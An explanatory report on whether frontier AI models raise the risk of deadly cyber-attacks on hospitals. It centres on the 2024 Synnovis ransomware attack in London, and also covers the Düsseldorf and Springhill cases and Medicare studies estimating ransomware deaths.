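# Frontier AI and the risk of lethal cyber-attacks on hospitals and other critical services

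## How a cyber-attack can cause deaths, and what AI might change

A lethal cyber-attack is an attack on computer systems that causes or contributes to a death, whether or not the attacker intended it. The best-documented candidates are ransomware attacks on hospitals and the companies that serve them. Ransomware is malicious software that makes data or systems unusable, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand payment. In June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for London hospitals. In a statement reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

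Since then, the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, have become able to do much of the technical work of breaking into a network. This raises the concern that people who could never have attacked a hospital may now be able to try. Whether that concern is justified depends on how attacks harm patients, what has made attacks hard to carry out, and which of those difficulties AI removes.

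### How hospital care depends on computers

When a doctor in an emergency department orders a blood test on a screen, the laboratory's software matches the tube to the patient and sends the result back to the ward. A CT scan goes into an image archive, and the radiologist who reads it may be in another building. The electronic patient record connects these systems. *Electronic patient record systems*, a page from England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, describes software that stores a patient's clinical information and may also handle orders for medicines and tests. HSSIB is investigating what happens when hospitals lose these systems, through cyber-attack or otherwise, and expects to report in spring 2027.

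Blood transfusions also depend on computers. The wrong blood type can kill, so a laboratory has to match donor blood to the patient. *Ransomware*, a 2024 commentary by Horne, Mott and MacColl for the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that when digital pathology goes down, laboratories test more slowly and for fewer patients. Hospitals then fall back on O-negative blood, which they can give in an emergency without further tests. Only 8% of people have that type, and it already makes up 13% of hospital requests. Blood also expires quickly, so nobody keeps a large reserve.

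The failed computer may belong to an outside supplier rather than the hospital. Hospitals rely on suppliers for laboratories, record systems and much else, so an attacker can stop a hospital's blood tests without ever having heard of the hospital. The RUSI paper lists this reliance among the reasons why health care is so exposed, along with years of neglected security and systems that contractors, often the lowest bidders, built piecemeal.

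*When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes a ransomware attack that locked the computers of Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, on 13 October 2021. Staff did not know who had appointments or which patients were on their wards. They carried hand-labelled blood samples to the laboratory, took the results by phone and photographed scans with their smartphones. The blood bank had no record of returning patients' blood types, so doctors cut transfusions to a minimum. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the image archive in the second, full patient records in the fourth and email in the eighth.

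Over those weeks the hospital averaged 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019. Births and heart catheterisations showed no statistically significant change. The hospital had postponed whatever could wait and sent complicated cases elsewhere. That is roughly what a good response looks like, but it depends on other hospitals being able to take those patients.

### Three routes from an attack to a death

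A cyber-attack on a hospital can cause deaths by delaying care. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers 316 reported harms from 59 published studies and from posts on Reddit. Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries stand out because minutes or hours decide their outcome. One hospital worker reported that troponin results were running four hours late. Doctors use this blood test, which measures a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, to help tell whether chest pain is a heart attack or something less serious. Delay can also cause harm more slowly, as when a gap in a course of radiotherapy gives a tumour time to regrow. The review is better evidence of how patients are harmed than of how often, because more than half of its reports (184) come from social media. Clinicians on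 the team could screen these posts for relevance but had little means of confirming them.

**Distance.** When a hospital cannot safely take patients, ambulances go to another one (ambulance diversion). A patient who is bleeding internally may then arrive too late for surgery to help. In September 2020, a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, died after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital meant she was diverted to an emergency department more than an hour away. Prosecutors concluded that they could not prove the attack had caused her death, according to RUSI. She might have died anyway, and there is similar uncertainty in nearly every case of this kind.

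Diversion also strains nearby hospitals that were not attacked. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examined two working emergency departments near four hospitals under attack. At those two departments, ambulance arrivals rose by 35.2%, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled.

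**Altered data or equipment.** An attack can leave a system running but make it give wrong results. *CT-GAN* (2019) showed how an attacker could use AI to add lung cancer to a CT scan or remove it. If the cancer were removed, a patient with a treatable tumour could be sent home with a clear result while the cancer grew. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), a warning from the US medical regulator, covers bedside monitors that an outsider could crash or control remotely, corrupting the data. If a monitor falsely showed a steady heartbeat, nurses might not realise that a patient's heart was failing. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from these flaws.

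A more ordinary attack, meant only to lock a hospital's files, can also leave staff working from false information. According to the studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed, laboratory staff have reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number during outages, and cancer specialists have had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

### The stages of a ransomware attack

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA), describes ransomware as a business in which different criminals handle different stages and sell their work to one another. How AI might change this business depends on which kinds of work are scarce.

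*Getting in* takes either a stolen password or a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. Most criminals collect access to thousands of organisations in bulk and then decide which are worth attacking, rather than starting with a particular hospital. Stolen log-ins typically cost under $100, while brokers charged thousands of dollars for access that they had tested and traced to a sizeable company. Finding a new vulnerability takes expertise, but most criminals have not needed one. After a software maker releases a fix, an exploit (a working method of using the flaw) is usually on sale or free within a week, and many organisations are slow to install the fix.

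*Spreading* means moving from the first machine to the rest of the network. Attackers mostly use legitimate tools made for administrators and security testers, which are easy to get. Using them well is harder because every network is different, and NCSC and NCA note that many criminals are not experts at it. The way criminals split the money also suggests that using the software is harder than getting it. In the most common arrangement, "ransomware as a service", a group rents out its software to affiliates who carry out the break-in. The affiliates usually keep the larger share because they bring more skill and do more of the work.

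*Stealing data* lets the attacker make a second threat, to publish patients' records. The theft takes time and some judgement about what is worth taking. The ransomware group often provides the website for the leak. When the victim is a health service, some criminals steal data without locking its systems, which spares patients most of the harms above.

*Disabling systems* is the stage that stops care, and its tools may be the easiest to buy. Ransomware is not difficult for a programmer to write. The source code for one well-known strain was on sale for $2,000, and code for others has leaked and is free. Most ransomware also deletes local backups, which slows recovery.

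*Demanding payment* involves negotiating with the victim and then laundering the money. Ransomware groups provide messaging portals for the negotiation, and specialist services move the cryptocurrency. Many victims never pay, so an attacker has to keep finding new ones.

An attack's skill barrier is the expertise, time and money a person needs to carry it out. By 2023 that barrier was already low for some parts of an attack, because a newcomer could rent or buy much of what was needed. The middle stage, inside the victim's network, still took patient and varied work.

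### An AI that advises and an AI that acts

A chatbot can reduce the expertise a person needs, for example by explaining an error message or drafting a convincing email, but the person still has to know what to ask, act on the answer and notice when it is wrong. An AI agent works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next one. An agent can do some of the work itself, so the person may need less time as well as less expertise, and one person can run several agents at once.

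Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools available. An attacker with $2,000 can already buy ransomware on the criminal market just described, so a model that writes it adds little. A model that helped the attacker move through an unfamiliar network would add much more.

Evidence on whether AI makes people better at hacking is mixed. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants of varying skill attempted security challenges, half with AI tools and half without. RAND's first takeaway was "limited evidence of uplift". The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which later releases have overtaken, so its result is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on the help AI can now give.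 In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) studied a system of AI agents in hacking competitions for learners and found that it helped a novice get started by providing an overview and a structure to follow. However, practice exercises have known solutions and no defenders, so helping a novice start one doesn't show that the novice could break into a hospital's systems.

### The argument in five premises

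In April 2026 the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in the Guardian that the danger had become pressing, linking the London attack to Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from Anthropic. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Attacks on critical services, meaning those whose interruption endangers life or public safety, can kill.
2. Scarce skill limits how many such attacks happen.
3. AI models supply that skill.
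4. People who would misuse the models can obtain them.
5. Defenders do not improve as fast.

The claim that cyber-attacks can kill is the least disputed of these, though it is much harder to establish how often they do. The claim about scarce skill is weaker than it seems. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground cybercrime communities, found that technical skill matters only marginally to success in that economy, and that AI had done little to lower the barrier for novices. Those who benefited were mostly people who were already skilled. If skill was never the main limit, supplying more of it changes less than the argument implies.

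I would not want to lean on that finding too heavily, and

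## The 2024 ransomware attack on London's pathology laboratories

Britain's main evidence that a cyber-attack can contribute to a death comes from the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood, urine and tissue for the health service in south-east London. SYNLAB, a large European laboratory firm, owns it jointly with two NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals): Guy's and St Thomas', and King's College Hospital. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists the other services that depended on it, including the Lewisham and Greenwich trust's hospitals, the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, district nurses, and GPs in six boroughs. Some hospitals elsewhere in the country also send it samples for specialist tests.

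On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit almost all of Synnovis's computer systems. There is no sign that the attackers entered the hospitals' own networks, but the two trusts that own Synnovis postponed more than 800 planned procedures in the first week.

### What stopped working

SYNLAB's *Cyberattack Information Centre* (2025), a collection of the company's updates, describes problems at every step of testing. The laboratories' analysers could no longer identify incoming samples, and staff could not send results electronically. Staff switched to paper, which is much slower.

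A transfusion specialist told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Claims Journal (2024), that doctors could still open their patients' electronic records. However, a Synnovis tool that copied test results into those records was not working. Staff could therefore be unable to tell whether a patient's kidneys were failing, even if all the computers on their ward were running.

NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (14 June 2024) reported that testing was at about 10% of normal capacity. The laboratories reserved half of that for patients at the two big trusts, and GPs could send blood only for urgent tests. Work on tissue samples and cervical smears continued as normal.

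Emergency departments stayed open, so the hospitals made room by postponing care that could wait. Between 3 and 9 June the two trusts postponed 814 planned procedures, including 97 cancer treatments, and 736 hospital outpatient appointments. They also rescheduled five caesarean sections and gave up 18 donated organs, mostly kidneys, to other trusts. Patients waiting for those organs in south-east London did not receive them, though patients elsewhere presumably did.

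Much of the response relied on staff and capacity from elsewhere. St George's, a large hospital in south-west London, took some of the sickest patients, including people who needed major surgery. SYNLAB sent clinical and IT staff from its other British laboratories and from 12 other countries. GPs' urgent samples went to other laboratories in London.

### Why O-type blood ran short

After the attack, the two trusts could no longer match donor blood to each patient. They used O-type blood instead, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*.

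Hospitals across England draw on the same national blood supply, so the extra demand in London could have endangered patients at hospitals that did not use the company's laboratories. In the first fortnight, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs that supply, urgently asked O-negative and O-positive donors to give blood. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* (2025) later reported that several hospitals had come close to limiting transfusions to the most critical patients.

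NHS England says the attack contributed to the shortage but was not its only cause. The NHS appealed for donors again in June 2025 because stocks remained low, and it is hard to know how much of that was due to the attack a year earlier.

### How long recovery took

Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 connected systems, starting with those that mattered most to patients. NHS England announced that by 15 August the core systems were working and GPs in Bexley, Lewisham and Greenwich could use the laboratories again. GPs in the other three boroughs regained access by late September, and Synnovis restored the transfusion laboratories in the autumn. PublicTechnology's *Synnovis concludes probe into complex NHS cyberattack* (2025) reports that Synnovis no longer uses any of the infrastructure that the attackers hit.

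Synnovis estimated its loss from the attack at £32.7 million. HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, put the cost to the local NHS at £35.7 million and warned that the two figures might overlap.

NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), a set of answers for the public dated November 2025, says that services were fully restored in December 2024 and that the attack is no longer disrupting them. This is hard to reconcile with The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026), which draws on freedom of information requests. More than 18 months after the attack, South London and Maudsley still had no electronic way to order tests or receive results. The laboratory phoned through critical results and sent the rest on paper or as PDFs, which staff uploaded by hand. By early January 2026 the trust estimated that 161,560 reports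 had reached patients' records late, and it had logged 122 safety incidents in which a result was wrong, late or unavailable.

Perhaps both accounts are right, and Synnovis's laboratories were back to normal but this one trust's connection to them was not. That disruption would still matter to a psychiatric patient on lithium, who needs regular blood tests because the drug becomes poisonous at a dose not far above the effective one.

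### One supplier, many hospitals

Neighbouring hospitals in south-east London often relied on the same laboratory, so when it failed they could not send their samples to each other. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025), which summarises HSJ's reporting, reports that pathology systems were largely out of action at 192 GP practices. The GP tests that went ahead had to go to the networks for north central and south-west London, which also had their own patients to serve.

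Concentrating pathology in a few large laboratories makes fuller use of expensive analysers and lets specialists work in one place, but a failure at one of them then affects everyone who relies on it at once. The Israeli hospital in the previous section lost far more of its own computers than the London hospitals did, but it could send complicated cases to neighbouring hospitals that were working normally.

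The trusts knew about the general danger. According to the Bloomberg article, directors at Guy's and St Thomas' asked in January 2024 whether anyone was monitoring the links with outside companies well enough. In April, two months before the attack, a board report still rated cyber-security a high risk. Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the weaknesses in the board's papers contributed to what happened at Synnovis.

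In autumn 2024, the trusts answered local residents' questions in Lambeth Together's *Lambeth Q&A response* (2024). They said they managed the Synnovis contract mainly by checking that the company delivered its tests, under a specification that included IT requirements. When one resident asked whether Synnovis had been easier to attack than the trusts themselves, they replied that they could not say without a full comparison of the systems. The answer is fairly striking from two of the company's three owners, although few hospitals could probably have done better.

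The attackers came in through a supplier, but patients' blood tests were just as late as they would have been after a direct attack on the hospitals. At a conference that September, one NHS security official suggested celebrating attackers' shift to suppliers as a sign of how strong the hospitals' own defences had become. He may well have been right about the defences.

Joe Harper, the chief information officer at King's, would judge a hospital by whether it can keep treating patients while its systems are down. He thinks it is unrealistic to aim for a hospital that nobody can hack (ICT&health, *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?*, 2026). In 2024, that meant King's had to keep treating patients without a pathology laboratory that it relied on but did not run.

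### Qilin, the ransom and the stolen data

The attackers were Qilin, a Russian-speaking group active since 2022 that had claimed more than 100 victims. It rents its software to affiliates, the "ransomware as a service" model described earlier. Researchers quoted by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that affiliates kept up to 80% of ransoms of $3 million or less and up to 85% of larger ones.

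A representative of the group told Bloomberg that it wanted $50 million, according to a second article in Claims Journal (2024). At Qilin's usual rates, an affiliate could have kept up to $42.5 million. The group set a 120-hour deadline, but SecurityWeek's *Synnovis Confirms Patient Information Stolen in Disruptive Ransomware Attack* reports that Synnovis never paid.

Qilin's representative said the hackers were sorry for the people who suffered but refused to take the blame. They described the attack as revenge for Britain's part in a war they would not name, though their ransom demand makes it difficult to take the political motive seriously. If the apology was at all sincere, the hackers did not set out to hurt patients, but stopping the blood tests hurt them anyway.

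On 20 June the group published files it had stolen from a drive that Synnovis used for administration. There is no evidence that it published the main laboratory database. The Record reported that the files contained data on more than 900,000 people, including forms that named patients with symptoms of cancer or sexually transmitted infections. Synnovis's early statements made the leak sound less serious, mentioning names, NHS numbers and test codes.

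The files were so fragmentary that Synnovis took until November 2025 to work out whose they were. It then told the hospitals and clinics concerned and left each to decide how to tell its patients, so notices were still coming out two years after the attack. In June 2026 Bedfordshire's hospitals announced that the files covered about 32,927 people, some of them tested as long ago as 2011 (Digital Health, *Almost 33,000 Bedfordshire patients had data stolen in cyber attack*, 2026). An Essex trust disclosed a few days later that it was also affected (Scroxton, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, 2026). It had lost more than 2,000 records and was still working out which patients they belonged to, according to Healthcare Management's *Trust reveals thousands of records were stolen during cyber attack*.

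Some people may never find out that they were affected. North Cumbria Integrated Care's *Details of the incident* says the trust is putting a notice on its website instead of writing to everyone affected, because it cannot be sure its contact details are current.

### What the official totals leave out

Most accounts of the attack cite 10,152 postponed acute outpatient appointments and 1,710 postponed elective (planned) procedures. These figures come from NHS England's weekly updates and had reached those totals by 22 September 2024, when the week's increase was only six appointments and five procedures.

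Nearly half of the postponed procedures fell in the first week, compared with only about 7% of the postponed outpatient appointments. Surgery seems to have recovered fairly quickly, perhaps because other hospitals could take patients or because O-type blood was enough for many operations. The disruption to clinics developed more slowly and lasted longer.

Both totals cover only two trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', although later news reports have sometimes presented them as national figures. The Lewisham and Greenwich trust told The Record that it had cancelled more than 11,000 appointments, which is more than the official outpatient total for the two worst-hit trusts combined. It may have counted differently, for example by including visits just to have blood taken, in which case the numbers would not be comparable. But the official figures clearly leave out much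 of the disruption outside the two trusts.

They also omit the blood tests that GPs deferred or never ordered. I know of no published total for these tests, which may matter as much as the postponed operations. Patients whose operations were postponed are on a list and will be given a new date, but there is no such list of patients whose GPs held off testing them for tiredness that turns out to be caused by leukaemia.

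NHS England labelled all these figures unvalidated management information, but published them so that the public could see roughly what was going on, which was surely better than waiting. The figures count rearranged care. Most of the patients affected probably came to no lasting harm, and the totals don't show which ones did.

### Three counts of harmed patients

The NHS relied on staff reports to find out who was hurt, and graded each reported incident by the harm it caused. *Low* harm means the patient needed extra observation or minor treatment, and at most one further visit to a GP, clinic or emergency department. *Moderate* harm means the patient needed more follow-up than that, lost some independence for less than six months, or had a treatment work less well, but didn't need immediate life-saving care. *Severe* harm includes permanent injury, a need for life-saving care and a probable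 loss of life expectancy.

Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of 'moderate' patient harm* (2024) reported the first count of cases of patient harm, which came from the body that coordinates the NHS in south-east London. Two months later, Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported figures that Bloomberg had obtained. HSJ published a third count a year after the attack.

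| Published | Reported by | Low | Moderate | Severe | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Digital Health | 114 | 5 | none reported | 119 |
| January 2025 | Digital Health, from Bloomberg | over 120 | 11 | 2 | over 133 |
| June 2025 | Patient Safety Learning, from HSJ | 155 | 14 | 1 | 170 |

These are successive attempts to count the effects of one event, so adding them together would count many patients two or three times.

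Unfinished reviews and later reports explain most of the growth. In November, reviewers had not finished assessing 91 incidents, 67 of them at King's. Staff also kept filing reports, and the number of incidents rose from 498 to nearly 600 by June. Most incidents in the first count had caused no identifiable harm.

The first count of 119 also left out any GP patients who were harmed. Its 114 cases of low harm equal the sum of the figures for King's, Guy's and St Thomas', and Lewisham and Greenwich. GPs had reported another 29 incidents, but these appeared as a single group of "low or no harm".

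The fall from two severe cases to one is harder to explain, and nobody seems to have published the reason. A reviewer may have learned more about one patient and moved that case down to moderate, which would fit the rise in moderate cases. Or Bloomberg's figures, which came from staff in at least four boroughs, may have covered a slightly different set of organisations. The January figure has not been disproved. Nor does it show that both patients were left with permanent damage, since a patient who needed emergency treatment and then recovered could also count as severe.

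In 2026, Guy's and St Thomas' told The Record that it had recorded no harm from the attack. The November 2024 count had listed 51 cases of low harm and all five cases of moderate harm for the same trust. The Record attributes such differences to how each organisation recorded the incident.

All three counts also depend on somebody noticing the harm. A nurse who waits six hours for a result can report the delay, but when a patient's diabetes slowly gets worse because of a missed test, both patient and doctor may fail to connect the two. Helen Hughes, who runs the charity Patient Safety Learning, made this point about long-term conditions when the first figures came out. I would treat 170 as a minimum, though it is probably a reasonable guide to the cases staff could see at the time.

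### What King's College Hospital said about the death

In June 2025 King's confirmed that one patient had "died unexpectedly" during the attack. Its investigation found "a number of contributing factors", including "a long wait for a blood test result", which the trust attributed to the attack's effect on pathology services.

A contributing factor is one of several things that an investigation finds helped cause a death. King's did not rank the factors or claim that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time. When The Record asked again in 2026, the trust said it could not determine whether the attack had directly affected the outcome. The hospital has never said that the attack "killed a patient", as a headline in ICT&health put it.

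The hospital's caution does not mean that the link is weak. Nick Woodier of HSSIB, the health safety investigator, told The Record that health care involves so many people and machines that investigators can rarely separate their effects, so safety scientists look for contributing factors. People who die in hospital are usually already ill, and often several things have gone wrong. If a failure had to be the only cause of a death to count as contributing to it, hardly any hospital failure would count.

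BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) notes that King's withheld the patient's age and the date of death, citing confidentiality. King's also withheld the other contributing factors. The public does not know which test was late, how long it took or what the doctors would have done with the result. These details about the test matter most for judging how large a part the attack played, because delaying a result that would have changed the treatment is very different from delaying one that would have confirmed what the doctors already suspected.

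It is also unclear whether the patient who died was the one counted as the single case of severe harm. About a week before King's confirmed the death, HSJ reported that the severe case had led to a safety investigation at the same trust.

The Record's account suggests that other cases could have gone unnoticed. King's found this death through a field it had added to its incident forms after the attack. Without that field, the delay might have been recorded as an ordinary late result. The death would not have shown up in national records either. The health department classed two cyber incidents in 2024 as potentially harmful to patients, meaning that each put more than 50 patients at risk, and recorded no excess deaths from either. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the attack, and a single death with several causes will not show up in that figure.

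### How the attackers got in

Many accounts attribute the attack to a lack of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The claim goes back to remarks Beverley Bryant made at a conference on 24 September 2024. She was the joint chief digital information officer of the two trusts when the attack happened, and was advising NHS England by the time of the conference. Digital Health's *Two-factor authentication may have stopped Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) quotes her as saying that, with two-factor authentication in place, the attack "may not have happened".

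Bryant was well placed to know, and the remark was suitably cautious. But a later opinion piece on a BMJ blog, *Why the NHS cybersecurity culture cannot be audited into existence* (Shabad, 2026), states as fact that multi-factor authentication would have prevented the attack. I can trace no official finding that supports this stronger claim.

Qilin's representative gave a different account, claiming that the attackers had used a "zero day", a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Bloomberg could not verify this, and criminals have an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that makes them look skilled over one in which they exploited a basic security lapse. But the claim matters because a second login step is little use against an attacker who can bypass the login. Both accounts could be partly true if the attackers got in through an unknown flaw and then used stolen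 passwords to move around the network.

Synnovis has disclosed very little. It declined to give details of the attack method while it was investigating, and it told Lambeth's residents that it does not discuss its security arrangements. It did say that after the attack it had reset passwords and expired its "MFA tokens", the credentials used in multi-factor authentication, which suggests that at least some of its systems already used multi-factor authentication. If so, the gap may have been a single account or remote connection that was not covered, which is a more common failure than having no protection at all.

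Criminals had already attacked SYNLAB's French business in June 2023 and its Italian one in April 2024. Two other gangs carried out those attacks, and nobody has shown a connection with the London one. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was still investigating the Synnovis attack when The Record asked in 2026. Its findings may settle how the attackers got in. For now, the most likely explanation is an ordinary weakness in the login, though this rests on one well-informed person's account.

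### An attack that did not need AI

No published account attributes any role in the attack on Synnovis to AI. Criminals carried it out in mid-2024, using a business model and a type of software that were already well established. The case supports the premise that cyber-attacks can contribute to deaths, but it is not direct evidence that AI makes such attacks more likely.

The attack may count slightly against the idea that a shortage of skilled attackers protects hospitals. If Bryant is right, the attackers needed only a working password and a login that required nothing else. Stolen passwords were already cheap, so the attackers would not have needed an AI model that could discover unknown flaws. If Qilin's representative was telling the truth about the zero day, the attack did depend on something rare, and a model that could find such flaws would matter much more.

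Once inside, the attackers still had to find their way through dozens of connected systems, copy the files and disable almost everything. An AI agent might take over this kind of varied work that requires patience, but it is also the part of the attack the public knows least about. Synnovis has not disclosed how long the attackers were inside, how many people the attack took or where they struggled. Without those facts, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a novice with a frontier model could have done the same.

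## Measuring deaths from attacks on hospitals

King's College Hospital could connect a death to the Synnovis attack because its investigators only had to identify what had contributed to the death. Prosecutors and courts usually have to decide whether the patient would have lived without the attack, which nobody can observe. People have tried to settle this for one patient in Germany and another in Alabama. Health economists have instead compared thousands of patients, which lets them estimate how many extra deaths there were but not which patients died because of an attack.

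### The woman diverted from Düsseldorf University Hospital

In September 2020, ransomware hit about 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. The attackers seem to have meant to hit Heinrich Heine University, which is affiliated with the hospital. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* reports that they left a note asking the university to get in touch. The Local reports that the attackers handed over a key to unlock the data after police told them patients' lives were at risk.

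The diverted patient mentioned earlier, a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, went to a hospital in Wuppertal, where her treatment began about an hour late. The state justice ministry suggested that the delay had killed her, and some observers called her death the first caused by ransomware. Prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide.

Prosecutors investigated the death thoroughly. Vumetric's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020), which summarises a Wired article, describes an autopsy, consultations with doctors and a minute-by-minute reconstruction of events. The prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, came to believe that the woman was already so ill when the ambulance reached her that she would have died at any hospital. Prosecutors had closed the homicide investigation by mid-November, according to TechTarget.

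Hartmann's view goes further than saying that the evidence was insufficient, but it doesn't quite show that the delay was harmless. If, for illustration, her chance of survival was 20% in Düsseldorf and 10% an hour later in Wuppertal, the attack would have halved her chances, yet she would probably have died either way. A criminal court has to reach a conclusion about her in particular, and it could never convict on odds like those. A count of ransomware deaths that depends on such verdicts will therefore leave out nearly everyone in her position.

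### The baby born at Springhill Medical Center

Nicko Silar was born at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on 17 July 2019, during a three-week ransomware attack. She had severe brain injuries and died the following year, after months of intensive care at another hospital. AP (2021) reports that her mother, Teiranni Kidd, first sued Springhill while Nicko was still alive.

The umbilical cord had wrapped around the baby's neck. This can cut off the oxygen supply, and a change in heart rate is often the first warning. The lawsuit alleged that the attack had disabled equipment that would have alerted the obstetrician. Keri Forsythe-Stephens, writing in a medical equipment trade magazine, describes text messages that Kidd included in the suit. In them, the obstetrician and a nurse manager called the outcome "preventable", and the obstetrician said she would "100%" have performed a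 caesarean section if she had known about the baby's heart rate.

If those messages are accurate, the link to the attack is much stronger than in Düsseldorf, because the missing information was specific and the doctor said what she would have done with it. King's has withheld the equivalent details about its patient's late blood test.

However, Kidd sued the hospital rather than the hackers, and much of her case was about how the hospital behaved. According to HIPAA Journal, she alleged that the attack had distracted the staff from doing tests that would have revealed the cord. She also said that nobody had told her about the attack and she would have given birth elsewhere if she had known. Jurors could have believed all of this and still disagreed about how much the attack was to blame.

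The two sides agreed to settle in April 2024, so no jury decided the case. The court documents do not disclose the amount. A month later, Kidd alleged that the hospital had not paid it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital hasn't paid ransomware settlement, patient says*. Hospitals settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the agreement is weak evidence about what caused the death.

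### Comparing patients who were in hospital when an attack began

Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, began thinking about deaths from ransomware after she heard a ransom negotiator on the podcast Tradeoffs. The negotiator's account suggested that nobody could predict where or when the next attack would come. Neprash later explained on the podcast (Tradeoffs, 2023) that if attacks come without warning, hospitals cannot empty their beds beforehand, so chance determines which patients are there on the day. A researcher can then compare those patients with similar patients elsewhere, almost as in an experiment.

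She did not assume she would find harm. Much American hospital care seems not to affect patients' health, so a hospital that provided less care for a few weeks might not harm anyone.

Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay published a working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), and later a journal version (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). They built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these attacks, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked those hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. A claim is essentially a bill, and it records whether the patient left hospital alive.

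For each attacked hospital, the researchers took everyone admitted in the five weeks before the attack and compared the patients who were still there when it began with those whose stay had already ended. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker, because sick people stay longer. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison, around the same date, at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. They excluded hospitals in the attacked hospital's own area, since those might have been coping with its diverted patients.

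The appendix to the journal version shows this calculation. At hospitals that were not attacked, patients who were still in hospital on the day of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die there than those whose stay had ended. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 1.2 points wider. This difference is the estimated effect of the attack, and it rose to 1.27 points after Neprash and colleagues adjusted for age, existing illnesses and the kind of treatment each patient needed.

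They also compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals that ransomware would hit at least five weeks later. If hackers tend to pick hospitals that are unusual in some way, the hospitals hit later should be unusual in the same way.

| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths in hospital (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGlave and colleagues, 2023 | Others in the same state | 0.77 | 21% |
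| McGlave and colleagues, 2023 | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36% |
| Neprash and colleagues, 2026 | Similar ones in the same state | 1.27 | 34% |
| Neprash and colleagues, 2026 | Attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

The smallest of these estimates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07), while both 2026 estimates pass it comfortably. The most likely reason the same-state comparison changed is that the journal version uses only hospitals that resemble the attacked ones. This is a sensible improvement, because attacked hospitals are larger than average and much less likely to be small and rural. But the result depends noticeably on which hospitals the researchers choose for comparison.

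### From a death rate to a number of deaths

Neprash and colleagues estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, as Straw and colleagues report. That is about one death a month. SecureWorld (2024) reported an earlier estimate of 42 to 67 deaths.

An attack raised the death rate in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.74% to 5.01%. For a rise of that size to cause the 69 deaths, about 5,430 Medicare patients must have been in hospital when the attacks began (69 divided by 0.0127). About 203 of them would have died at the baseline rate, and about 272 at the higher rate.

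The range of 69 to 76 deaths reflects only the choice between the two comparison groups, and the statistical uncertainty is much larger. The rise of 1.27 percentage points has a standard error of 0.44, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. For the same 5,430 patients, that is about 22 to 116 deaths.

The rise of "34 percent" also needs some care because it compares the extra deaths with a baseline rate of 3.74%, which mostly describes patients whose stay had already ended. The patients still in the hospital were sicker, and roughly 6% of them would have died without an attack. An extra 1.27 percentage points is a rise of about a fifth over that rate. This doesn't change the estimated number of extra deaths, but it suggests that an attack raises a typical patient's risk of dying by less than a third.

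The estimate of 69 to 76 ransomware deaths in American hospitals leaves out younger patients and older patients whose Medicare cover comes through a private insurer. It also leaves out people who fell ill during an attack and reached another hospital too late.

### Could something else explain the rise?

Attacked hospitals send patients elsewhere, which changes the mix of people they treat. McGlave and colleagues found that in the first week of an attack, ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and the share of admissions for heart attacks, strokes and sepsis fell by about 12%. Comparing patients treated during an attack with those treated before it would therefore be misleading. Following only patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began mostly avoids this problem, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted.

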